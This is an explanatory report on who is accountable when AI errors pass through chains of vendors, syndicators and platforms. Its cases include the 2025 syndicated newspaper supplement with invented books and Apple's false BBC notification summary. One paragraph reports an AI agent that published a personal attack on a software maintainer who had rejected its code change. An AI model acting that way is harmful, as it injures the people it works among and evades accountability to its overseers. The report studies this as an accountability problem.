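# Who answers for AI errors that pass through chains of vendors, syndicators and platforms

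## How an AI output passes through several companies, and what accountability requires

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's mistakes often reach the public through a different organisation from the one that built it. Software companies, contractors, content agencies and platforms may stand between the two. Together they form a supply chain, which consists of the organisations that make, adapt, pass on and use an AI system or its output before it reaches the person affected. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have asked since the 1990s who should answer for a computer error when many people contributed to it. The question has become harder now that companies build their products on AI models that other companies own and run.

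### One article and six parties

Suppose a local newspaper article on preserving vegetables at home gives a heating time too short to make a jar of beans safe. A reader follows the advice and falls ill. The heating time came from a language model, a program that produces text from patterns it learned in other text. Five parties handled the figure before it reached the reader.

| Party | What it does | What it can see | What it earns |
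|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains a general AI model and offers access to it | Requests from the vendor's account | A fee per request |
| Vendor | Sells a writing tool built on the model | The contractor's instructions and the text that came back, but little about the model's training | A monthly subscription |
| Contractor | Writes the article with the tool | The brief and the draft | A fee for the piece |
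| Syndicator | Licenses the same article to many newspapers | The finished article and its own client list | A licence fee from each newspaper |
| Publisher | Prints the article under its own name | The finished page | Sales and advertising |
| Reader | Follows the advice | The newspaper's name, perhaps a byline | Nothing |

The example is invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. A syndicated newspaper supplement that recommended nonexistent books passed through a similar chain. The terms at the top of the chain are ordinary too. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) reports that AI service providers bill customers by the request, mostly on standard-form contracts, and make few if any checks on who the customers are or what they intend. Nobody in the table earns more by checking the heating time, and the contractor, who is paid a flat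 fee, earns less per hour by doing so.

Parties nearer to the model's maker are "upstream" and those nearer to the reader are "downstream". The newspaper is also the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system or its output on the public, though its editors may not know they are using AI.

### Accountability as a relation

Most research on AI defines accountability more narrowly than everyday speech, which treats it as a virtue close to openness or good conduct. The narrower definition comes from Bovens (2007), a scholar of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can include a fine, damages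 or a lost reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still obtain redress by reporting to a parliament that can.

According to Bovens, being held to account differs from merely giving out information because it can lead to consequences. A newspaper that prints "produced with the help of AI" under an article has been transparent, but it has not yet had to answer questions about what the article says.

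The sick reader's case raises four questions: who must explain how the wrong heating time got into print, who must correct it, who must pay, and who could have prevented it. Each may have a different answer. The contractor could have prevented the error most easily, by looking up the time in a food-safety guide. Only the syndicator knows every newspaper that took the article, so a full correction has to go through the syndicator. The publisher may be the only party with enough money to cover a hospital bill. Explaining the error may require logs that the vendor holds.

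Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that a society may designate someone as accountable because they are wealthy, can explain what happened or hold a certain position in a hierarchy, even if they did not directly cause the harm. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) sort the possible responses to harm in AI supply chains into halting it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Explanation is not on their list, but it needs its own place because an injured person who cannot find out what happened will seldom know whom to ask for the other responses.

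### From many hands to many firms

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described why computing tends to leave such questions unanswered. Her best-known reason is the "many hands" problem, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome that many people helped produce. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, restate the argument by noting that the person closest to an accident often did not make the decision behind it. Nissenbaum found the difficulty at four levels. Companies write software, and no one person makes all the decisions. Separate teams write separate modules and borrow others from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, and it runs on hardware that may itself be at fault.

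She named three further barriers to accountability. Developers call errors "bugs", as if they were unavoidable. People blame the computer, which cannot bear blame. And software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for what they do.

Machine learning has increased the number of people involved in building a system. Cooper and colleagues describe one group choosing the data, another choosing the type of model, another training and comparing versions, and yet another monitoring the result in use. Many products start from a model trained by a different company, so the work of many people there arrives as a single component. An error rate that the developers knew about and accepted can also look like a natural property of statistics, whereas an older program's failure would have looked like a mistake.

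Even so, this picture is mostly of one organisation that gathers components and ships a product, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that it no longer fits. With a cloud service, the provider never hands over the component. The vendor sends the contractor's instructions to the provider's servers and receives text, while the provider keeps running the model and can alter or withdraw it at will. Their examples include software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition for universities to monitor exams, and copywriting software built the same way on a model from OpenAI. Typically no firm controls the whole system, because each keeps control of its own part.

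The chain can also change from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues describe a video system in which one service detects a face, a second identifies the person, and a third records the sighting only if the identity calls for it. The companies involved depend on who is filmed, and the full list may become clear only once there is an outcome. An investigator can start with the relations between pairs of firms, which are steadier because an application written for one provider's service will usually keep using it.

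Faults pass downstream along these links. If a facial recognition service does badly on some groups of people, every application that relies on it inherits the weakness. Testing each component separately does not establish how they will behave together. A downstream firm may notice a fault only when its own product malfunctions, and may be unable to tell where the fault began.

A company that builds on another firm's AI service also cannot easily make anyone upstream listen, because its whole product may depend on a provider that has many other customers and depends little on any one of them. According to Cobbe and colleagues, providers use that advantage to set take-it-or-leave-it terms that give themselves control and disclaim responsibility for what customers do with the service. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research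 body, Brown (2023) warns that small firms serving the public will sometimes lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk. One of his examples is a company that sells hospitals a tool for finding lung cancer on X-rays and uses another company's voice recognition to transcribe doctors' comments. If the voice model transcribes a comment wrongly, the hospital encounters the error first, but the firm that can fix it is two steps up the chain. Brown therefore wants a way for complaints to go up the chain as well as for information to come down it.

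### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor cannot see who else is involved or what they do. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with. Beyond those, it may know nothing and have no way to find out. In the example, the model provider has never heard of the newspaper, and the newspaper may never have heard of the vendor.

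This matters for a popular kind of regulation that requires a firm to assess the risks of its system before using it. A sound assessment depends on how the system was made, which the provider partly knows, and where it will be used, which the deployer partly knows. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no single actor knows or controls enough of both to do the assessment reliably.

*Position is Power* (2025) describes another hidden element, system prompts, which are standing instructions that a company places ahead of whatever the user types. Each organisation in a chain can add its own, often without the others knowing. For example, the vendor of the writing tool might have told the model to sound confident and never to send people elsewhere for advice, and the contractor would see the confident prose but not those instructions.

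An outsider with time and computing power can trace more of the chain than any one participant, but not all of it. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 model providers, searched the web month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. The resulting map links about 9,700 organisations in what looks more like a network than a line, and some links form loops in which no organisation is clearly upstream of another. The map is most complete around the large model providers and omits private deals. It covers the reader's end of the chain least well, because arrangements such as a freelance writer's subscription to a writing tool are not publicly announced.

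### Data controllers as an early attempt to divide responsibility

European courts dealt with such chains in data protection law before generative AI was common. That law places primary responsibility on the "controller", the party that in fact controls the processing of personal data. As Cobbe and colleagues recount, the Court of Justice of the European Union has repeatedly held that one chain of processing can have several controllers. Firms may be joint controllers if they share an interest in the same processing, or separate controllers if their interests diverge. A firm can be a controller because of its influence over the processing, even if it never has access to the data. It is not usually responsible for stages before or after those it controls. It cannot escape its duties by using somebody else's platform, and courts give more weight to the facts than to the roles assigned in a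 contract.

Much of this careful scheme would carry over to AI errors, but it fits AI services badly. On the usual reading, the customer of an AI service is the controller, while the provider is often only a "processor", which acts on the controller's instructions and has limited obligations. A small company with no access to the model is therefore treated as being in charge of the firm that designed the model, runs it and wrote the contract. Providers tend to claim to be processors even where they use customers' data to improve their own services, and it takes a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation to overturn that claim. Joint controllers must also agree on who does what, which is hard for companies that do not know of each other. Cobbe and colleagues saw a related mismatch in the draft of the EU AI Act then under discussion.

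The scheme is also limited to personal data. It might apply to the newspaper's chain if the error were a false statement about a named cook, but not if it were a wrong heating time for beans.

### Three ways a gap opens

An accountability gap exists when several parties helped cause a harm but the injured person cannot make any of them explain it, correct it or pay for it. These gaps have three sources, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

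Sometimes nobody can identify the responsible party. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident involving an AI agent, a program that carries out many-step tasks with little supervision. The agent, which ran on the open-source software OpenClaw, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had a human-seeming identity on the code-sharing site GitHub, a blog and X, and the person running it could not be identified for more than a week. Hopkins and colleagues explain that a sentence cannot be reliably traced to its source from the text alone, because different models can produce the same output.

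In other cases the party is known but owes the injured person no legal duty. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability all along the chain. The reader with the beans has no contract with the provider, the vendor, the contractor or the syndicator, and local law determines whether any of them owes the reader a duty of care. Nguyen and colleagues also describe the reverse, "nominal responsibility", in which someone holds the duty on paper but has no authority over the system. An editor whom the publisher has made responsible for AI content, but who receives finished pages from a syndicator, would be close to that position.

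The remaining problem is that a duty may exist but the injured person cannot prove or enforce it. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) finds this in hiring software, where each party can claim to comply with the law while the combined system discriminates. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the organisation using a system may not know of the risks built into it. Firms keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and some risks arise only when different companies' technologies are combined. A claimant may also need evidence from a company in another country whose courts will not order the company to hand it over.

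Researchers disagree about how hard it is to prove who caused an error. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through reused models as a solvable technical challenge. A legal scholar who reviewed Cobbe, Veale and Singh's paper for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, is more pessimistic and writes that it may be impossible to tell which firm, or even which combination of firms, caused a given output. The two views can be reconciled. Good records could show who did what to the article on beans, but if a weak model, a prompt that called for a confident answer and a hurried writer together produced the wrong figure, the records could not show how much each contributed to the error.

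Courts have faced that difficulty before. One of the answers the reviewer lists is joint and several liability, under which an injured person can collect the whole sum from any liable party and leave the parties to divide the cost among themselves. This helps the injured person get paid, but it does little to get the error explained or corrected, and the firm that pays may be one that could not have prevented the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the organisation using the system mainly responsible, while giving others duties according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

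Nguyen and colleagues doubt that better rules and standards will always be enough. They draw on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions under which, they argue, accountability is unachievable "regardless of effort", and they find 17 of them in the OpenClaw case. Diffusion of responsibility between organisations comes up often in both the papers and the interviews. One engineer predicted that AI developers would use the excuse "I am just using someone else's component." But Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability may become possible once the arrangement of actors and institutions changes, and a new law or contract changes that arrangement. Their list is therefore more useful for identifying where accountability might fail than for proving that nothing can be done.

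### What firms record

Records are relevant to all three sources of a gap, but they cannot create a duty where the law has none. The study of hiring software recommends that vendors and employers document what each party contributed: training data, model design, later adjustment and settings. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems what records their organisations keep. About 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. The purpose was usually internal, with 74% citing monitoring or improving the system's performance and 65% citing checking that it worked correctly or finding faults. Only 11% had received outside questions or challenges about their records.

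Record-keeping also changed how people behaved. Of the 58 respondents who said it had changed their organisation, 50 thought the change was for the better. But 23 of the 100 said that employees had resisted or evaded it, and one described colleagues who altered data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. The figures are rough because they are self-reported by an online panel, mostly people with five years' experience or less. The survey also covers what organisations keep for themselves, not what they would give an outsider several steps down the chain.

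Cobbe and colleagues observe that a firm may not know which records to keep if it cannot see who is downstream, because it does not know to whom it may owe an explanation. The vendor of the writing tool, unaware that a newspaper had printed the heating time, might delete after a month the only log that would show where that time came from.

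## Invented books in a syndicated newspaper supplement

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement that recommended books that didn't exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer working for King Features, had taken the titles from a chatbot. King Features, a syndicator owned by Hearst and known mainly for comics and puzzles, sold the finished supplement, "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer", to both newspapers. The harm was slight, but several of the people involved explained themselves in public, which makes this chain unusually easy to follow.

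Only five of the 15 titles on the supplement's reading list were real, according to Connecticut Public's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. The list credited Isabel Allende with a climate novel called *Tidewater Dreams*, and Percival Everett, the winner of that year's Pulitzer Prize for fiction, with *The Rainmakers*. Neither book exists. The real titles included Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine* and Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*.

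Other pages contained invented experts. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, found a quotation from "Dr. Catherine Furst", supposedly a food anthropologist at Cornell University, who does not work there and seems not to exist. An article on hammocks cited a professor of leisure studies and her paper in an academic journal. The technology news site 404 Media searched the journal and found no trace of her (quoted in Miller, 2025, *Sun-Times in AI flap*). The supplement also quoted a real man, Mark Ellison, as an official of Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Ellison, who runs his own company nearby, told Beres and Warzel that he had never worked for the park service or communicated with Buscaglia.

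### From the chatbot to the Sunday paper

Buscaglia began the work in February for a March deadline, according to IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up*, a reprint of a Washington Post story. He considered checking the book-rating site Goodreads or calling local bookshops for recommendations, but asked a chatbot instead. He told the Post that it was either ChatGPT or Claude, while Beres and Warzel report that he admitted to using ChatGPT, so it is uncertain which company's model invented the titles.

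The writer did not look up the books. Mariotti's *Why Did No One at the Chicago Sun-Times Read* quotes his admission to the newspaper that he "just kind of republished this list". Like the contractor in the example of the beans, he was far from the readers. He had no particular city in mind as he wrote and did not know which newspapers would run the result.

In a statement in Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*, King Features said that it had a strict policy against using AI to create content, that the policy covered freelancers, and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI. Unless someone also checks the copy, such a policy works only if writers follow it or disclose their use of AI. By Buscaglia's account, King Features accepted his first draft without substantive changes. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to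 create a summer reading list*, found it unclear who at the company was responsible for editing the material. If an editor there did read the list, they let through ten false titles out of fifteen.

The newspapers then bought finished pages. Martha Bayne, a former editor at the weekly Chicago Reader, explains that the packager in such deals produces everything, including the layout, and a newspaper buys it as a business decision, to wrap around advertisements. The pages never go through the newsroom. In *journalism dreams*, Bayne adds that contracts for such content often require the newspaper to run it unchanged, though she does not say whether the contract for "Heat Index" did. Any fact-checking therefore falls to the packager.

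The Sun-Times's circulation department chose the supplement and put it into the paper. The arrangement was meant to save money at a newspaper where a fifth of the staff had taken buyouts two months earlier. The circulation staff did not show the pages to an editor. Victor Lim, a spokesman for Chicago Public Media, the non-profit organisation that owns the Sun-Times, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody at the company had reviewed the section and that the company had not historically reviewed inserts from King Features. He said the main reason was that another newspaper company supplied the inserts, and Chicago Public Media had wrongly assumed that somebody there would edit them.

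The assumption was natural but poorly supported. The Inquirer had bought comics, puzzles and other features from King Features for more than 40 years, but a comic strip has few facts to get wrong, so decades of satisfactory comics were weak evidence of how the company would edit a reading list. The Philadelphia Inquirer also said in *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) that its newsroom had no part in editing or producing the supplement.

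Readers knew the least about who had produced the section. Both newspapers put their own logos on the cover, and the Sun-Times did not mention that an outside company had produced it. Buscaglia's name was on most of the articles, but the reading list had no byline, so a reader who wanted to complain about *Tidewater Dreams* had only the newspaper's name.

### How readers found the error

The Inquirer published the supplement on Thursday 15 May and the Sun-Times on Sunday 18 May. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* gives a timeline of the discovery. On Monday evening a book blogger known as Tina TBR posted a photograph of the list and noted that many of the titles were fake. The Sun-Times missed the post. At 6:04 the next morning one of her followers put the photograph on the social network Bluesky, where it spread quickly. At 8:44 an executive emailed Melissa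 Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, who thought the picture was an AI-generated joke. The Sun-Times said on Bluesky at 9:19 that it was looking into it. The first news report, 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, followed at 10:46.

Nobody paid to work on the supplement found the mistake. A reader knew the authors' work well enough to notice books they had not written. The chance of a reader catching such an error depends on the subject. Thousands of people know what Isabel Allende has published, and a quick search exposes a false title, but a slightly wrong heating time for beans looks much like the right one.

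Only King Features, the syndicator, had a list of every newspaper that had bought the supplement, and it gave differing accounts of that list. In its statement to the Sun-Times, it referred to a "handful" of publishing partners that had acquired "Heat Index". Two days later, Bauder reported the company as saying that only the Sun-Times and the Inquirer had used it. Both may be true, if other newspapers had bought the supplement but not yet printed it. Outsiders could not tell whether any had, and a reader of another newspaper would have had to rely on King Features to warn that paper's editors.

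### What each party said and did

King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia and said it regretted the incident and was working with the newspapers involved. Its statement did not mention money. When Ragan called, the company's chief executive declined to comment, and a spokeswoman would not answer written questions about the AI policy.

The Sun-Times said that subscribers would not pay for the edition. It removed the section from the electronic version, promised to label outside material and hold it to newsroom standards, and began reviewing its dealings with King Features. On 29 May, Bell published an apology that listed five human mistakes, including her own quick approval of the deal. The newspaper's staff reported further errors in the supplement the same day. By the time Ragan wrote about the case, the company had a new policy requiring that licensed material be labeled with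 its origin, not look like the newsroom's work, and be reviewed by a standards team together with editors.

The Inquirer removed the supplement from its publishing system and said it was looking for ways to vet such sections better. Its publisher, Lisa Hughes, called the use of AI a violation of the newspaper's policies. But the writer had not received those policies. The Inquirer had never hired him, and he did not know he was writing for it. The Sun-Times had only a draft AI policy at the time, and Ragan points out that even a finished policy for its staff would not have covered the supplement.

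The remedies that the Sun-Times first announced were for subscribers and future readers. None was for Ellison, who was quoted on a subject he had never discussed with the writer, or for novelists such as Min Jin Lee, who had to tell the public that she had not written *Nightshade Market* and would not be writing it. The union of Sun-Times journalists complained that its members had known nothing about the section and that "slop syndication" had appeared alongside their work under the newspaper's name.

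### Whether the writer deserved all the blame

"It's on me 100 percent," Buscaglia wrote to NPR, adding that the mistake had nothing to do with the Sun-Times. King Features supported that view in its statement, describing him as a freelancer who had broken its strict policy.

Research on automation gives a reason to be suspicious when blame falls so neatly on one person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human nearest to an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that when the system fails, that person can take the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control over what happened, which protects the system's reputation.

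One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators there shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the indirect reading they used was misleading. A clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Newspapers reported the cause as human error. Elish grants that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse, but she objects to accounts that leave out the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it.

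Buscaglia had more control than the operators, who could not see the water level. He could have looked up 15 titles in a few minutes, and he knew that he should, because he told 404 Media that he always checks AI material before using it. The false experts elsewhere in the supplement make it hard to believe that the list was a single lapse, and he seemed unaware of them until Beres and Warzel asked. It is fair to blame him for the missing check, so he was not a crumple zone in that respect.

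The figure of "100 percent" is misleading, because others can also be to blame for the same published error. Buscaglia could have kept the false titles from reaching King Features by checking the list, and an editor there could have kept them from reaching any of the newspapers with a single check. He had no say in whether anyone read his copy after he sent it in. The companies had set up the process so that the only dependable check was his own, made late at night after a day job editing and proofreading for AT&T.

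Money was also a factor. Buscaglia told Beres and Warzel that he had sometimes seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words. At that rate, any time a writer spends checking facts is effectively unpaid. Zorn's *Artificial Ignorance* quotes the journalist Henry Grabar, who described Buscaglia as a victim of the decline in paid writing who had gone on to make it worse. Low pay does not excuse skipping checks, but it makes skipped checks predictable, so a company that buys cheap copy has a reason to have somebody read it.

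An editor could have searched for the ten books without knowing that Buscaglia had used a chatbot, and the titles would have been just as false if he had made them up himself. King Features emphasized the undisclosed use of AI, and disclosure would have warned the company to look harder. But the lack of disclosure does not explain why, on Buscaglia's account, his first draft went through almost untouched.

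Bell blamed more than the freelancer and the software. "At every step in the process, people made choices to allow this to happen," she wrote in a passage that Belshaw quotes in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*. The Chicago writer Dan Sinker, whom Belshaw also quotes, extended the blame to the editors, the business staff on both sides of the sale, the production staff and even the readers, who had taken two days to notice. This is partly true, but blame spread so widely is hard to act on, which is the problem of many hands again.

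Bovens would ask the more useful question of who explained themselves and who faced consequences. Buscaglia answered reporters' questions and lost the work. Bell explained her company's failures at length, including her own, and the Sun-Times gave up the price of an edition. King Features dropped Buscaglia but declined to say how it had edited the supplement, although the Sun-Times believed it was paying for editing. If Buscaglia served as a crumple zone for anyone, it was for King Features.

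### Sports Illustrated and its supplier's assurance

A similar arrangement had embarrassed Sports Illustrated in 2023, when its website was found to have carried product reviews under the names of authors who did not exist. A company called AdVon had supplied the reviews. The magazine's publisher said AdVon had assured it that people wrote the articles, and Sports Illustrated cut ties with the company.

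The Sun-Times had assumed that its supplier did the work properly, whereas the publisher of Sports Illustrated said its supplier had assured it of this. The difference may matter in a dispute between the publisher and its supplier, particularly if the assurance is in the contract, because a buyer has a better claim over a supplier's false statement than over its own mistaken assumption. The assurance did not help the magazine's readers. A publisher that wants to know whether an assurance is true still has to test it, and an editor could easily have started by asking to speak to one of the authors.

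Later news reports list the affair among AI scandals, but if the assurance is true, people wrote the reviews and signed them with invented names. Readers would hardly have been better off, because anyone who bought a bad product on the strength of a review would still have been unable to find the reviewer. The reading list in "Heat Index" had no byline, so complaints at least went to the newspaper, whereas a false byline directs them to someone who doesn't exist.

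### How publishers caught undeclared AI text in 2025 and 2026

False authors have since become a common problem for editors who deal with contributors directly. On 7 April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, published an opinion column by an outside writer. Kevin Edwards, the editor responsible, saw nothing odd in the text but became suspicious when the writer sent an invoice under a name that did not match the byline.

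Edwards then made the checks he had not made before. The social media links in the writer's emails were dead or had never existed. He contacted a company on the writer's résumé and found an editor there who had recognized the same person as a fake before publishing anything. The portrait was AI-generated. He also found a batch of unpublished AI-written columns under false names among other recent submissions from new authors, and he pulled three columns that the outlet had planned to run. The outlet replaced the published column with an editor's note. It also promised to train its staff on AI, edit opinion pieces more closely and recruit more writers through local networks.

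"The mistake was mine," Edwards wrote. Edwards, the last editor before the reader, took all the blame, as the person at the start of the chain had done in Chicago. Edwards had little alternative, because nobody could hold the writer to account without a real name.

Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases for the trade publication Press Gazette, that the technology magazine Wired caught a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in the same way in 2025. Payment is a good moment to catch an impostor, because a fake writer can hide their appearance and history but has to give somebody real details to collect the money.

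The Sun-Times would have learned nothing from the same check. Buscaglia was a real person with a career in newspapers, and any invoice for his work would have gone to King Features, which had hired him. A newspaper that buys finished pages from a syndicator never deals with the writer and so loses this accidental safeguard. Fact-checking would have caught the invented books, but an opinion column with few facts might have passed. A publisher worried about both fake writers and invented facts needs both checks.

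Editors can also catch impostors before they commission anything. Nuñez (2026) recounts in *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals about the future* how Nicholas Hune-Brown, of the online magazine The Local in Toronto, looked into a suspicious pitch and uncovered a freelancer who had been publishing fake stories in major newsrooms. Checking pitches this way takes time, and the number of pitches is growing. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, an editor at a science publication describes an influx of AI-written pitches.

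A case is harder to settle when the contributor is real and denies using AI. The New York Times forbids freelancers to submit anything that generative AI has produced, modified or enhanced, and it emailed them a reminder of the rule in 2026, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. The email came shortly after the newspaper's own Canada bureau chief printed an AI tool's summary of a politician's views as a quotation, but a spokesperson said the email was unrelated.

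On 25 November 2026 the newspaper published an essay by a psychotherapist, and readers ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, repeated the test and also found that AI had probably written more than 70% of the essay. The psychotherapist denies using AI for it and says that he and the editors revised it over several rounds. By his account, the essay had editors, unlike "Heat Index", but their work did not settle who or what wrote the first draft. The detector's result is evidence but not proof, and Edwards considers such programs unreliable.

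In *We Got Hosed*, the Martello Journal (2026) describes an anonymous email it received on 30 November, alleging that one of its contributors, a writer with many awards, had based much of a career on AI-generated text. The editors examined the work they had published by this writer, became convinced that some of it was AI-generated and apologised to their readers on 3 December. The contributor denies the allegation. The editors did not name the writer, saying that they are not experts in detecting AI text. Withholding the name protects someone who may be innocent, but other magazines and prize juries that accepted the writer's work may never learn that they have reason to check it.

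## False news summaries from Apple and Google

The newspapers that ran "Heat Index" bought pages that already contained the invented books. An error can also enter after publication, when a phone, search engine or chatbot rewrites an accurate story. The story's editor has not checked the rewritten version that readers see.

### A false headline under the BBC's name

Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in the United Kingdom in December 2024. One feature summarizes notifications when several from the same app pile up on an iPhone, as 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* explains. Within days, a summary of BBC News alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was under arrest over the murder of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported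 that he had. The summary's other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate.

The BBC complained to Apple. A BBC spokesperson, quoted in TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself*, said audiences must be able to trust anything "published in our name", including notifications. Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines* reports that Apple declined to comment. The same feature also shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, to "Netanyahu arrested", according to the software developer Simon Willison in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*.

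In early January 2025, after more false summaries of BBC alerts, Apple promised an update to make clear when its software had written a notification. On 16 January it released a test version of its phone software that switched off summaries for all news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics. News summaries returned in September 2025 with iOS 26. Users now choose whether to have them, and Apple warns on the settings screen that a summary may change the meaning of a headline. Neither change lets a publisher see or approve what appears under its name.

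As Willison understands it, a small Apple model writes the summaries on the phone. The wording depends on which alerts have collected there, so two readers of the same app can get different summaries. The BBC had sent correct alerts but did not see the summaries made from them, so it could learn of an error only if somebody reported it, preferably with a screenshot.

Correcting the error was even harder. The BBC's headline was right, so there was nothing on its website to change. A new alert saying that Mangione was unharmed would have passed through the same software. Apple could switch the feature off, but it may not have known how often the feature had gone wrong, because processing alerts on the phone keeps them private and need not leave a copy elsewhere. TheWrap reported that the false headline had gone to an unknown number of people.

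### How often AI assistants misreport the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tried to measure how common such errors are in chatbots. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in 14 languages. The EBU published the results that October in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

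The EBU–BBC study found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers and some kind of problem in 81%, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. About 20% had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information. Major sourcing errors were more common, at 31%, and included attributing false information to a news outlet, as Apple's software did to the BBC.

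Gemini, Google's assistant, raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. If all four assistants gave about the same number of answers, the other three had significant problems in roughly 35% of theirs. ASIS International puts Gemini's rate of significant sourcing problems at 72%, against less than 25% for each of the others. A gap that large suggests that much of the trouble came from how Google built Gemini, and that Google could have reduced it.

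A toolkit that the BBC/EBU team published alongside the study lists misattributed syndicated content among the assistants' errors. A chatbot may credit a newspaper with a story that an agency wrote, or the other way round. A reader who wants to complain could then start with the wrong company.

The graders worked for broadcasters, which have an interest in showing that AI companies misuse their journalism, though the graders were well placed to spot a distorted story. The rates are also already old. An earlier BBC study found significant problems in 51% of answers, compared with 37% in the equivalent part of the later study, and AI companies have since replaced the models the journalists tested. In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis and pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and media pluralism (EBU, 2025).

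### Whom a defamed person can sue

Suppose a newspaper reports on a fraud trial, and an AI summary of the story wrongly names a witness as the defendant. The witness has little chance of winning a lawsuit against the newspaper, because its story was accurate. The platform's system wrote the false sentence, but the platform may argue that it only passes on other people's reporting.

Whether that reply works depends on defamation law. In the Delaware ruling *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) lists what a plaintiff in that state must show. The statement must be defamatory, refer to the plaintiff, reach a third party who understood its defamatory character, and cause injury. For some serious accusations, the plaintiff need not prove a specific loss. American public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded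 whether it was. Private individuals usually need to prove only negligence.

Both standards are hard to apply to software. At a newspaper, malice is a reporter's or editor's state of mind, but nobody at an AI company writes a summary or reads it before the user does. Plaintiffs therefore tend to rely on what the company did after they complained.

American platforms may also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This is why people rarely succeed in suing a social network over a user's post. The protection does not apply if the service is itself responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling that applied this test to LiveRamp,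 a data company, and treated it as the provider of dossiers it had helped to create.

An AI summary seems an even clearer case, because the platform's own system generates the wording. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. A platform would have a better argument if its summary faithfully repeated a false claim from a page it linked to, since the claim would have come from another site. Google did not raise Section 230 when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's suit, so the judge did not need to decide whether it applied.

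### Why OpenAI won against Mark Walters

OpenAI won the first American ruling on a chatbot's alleged defamation. A journalist writing about a lawsuit had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. The summary described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, of fraud and embezzlement, but Walters had nothing to do with the case. He sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him without a trial on 19 May 2025.

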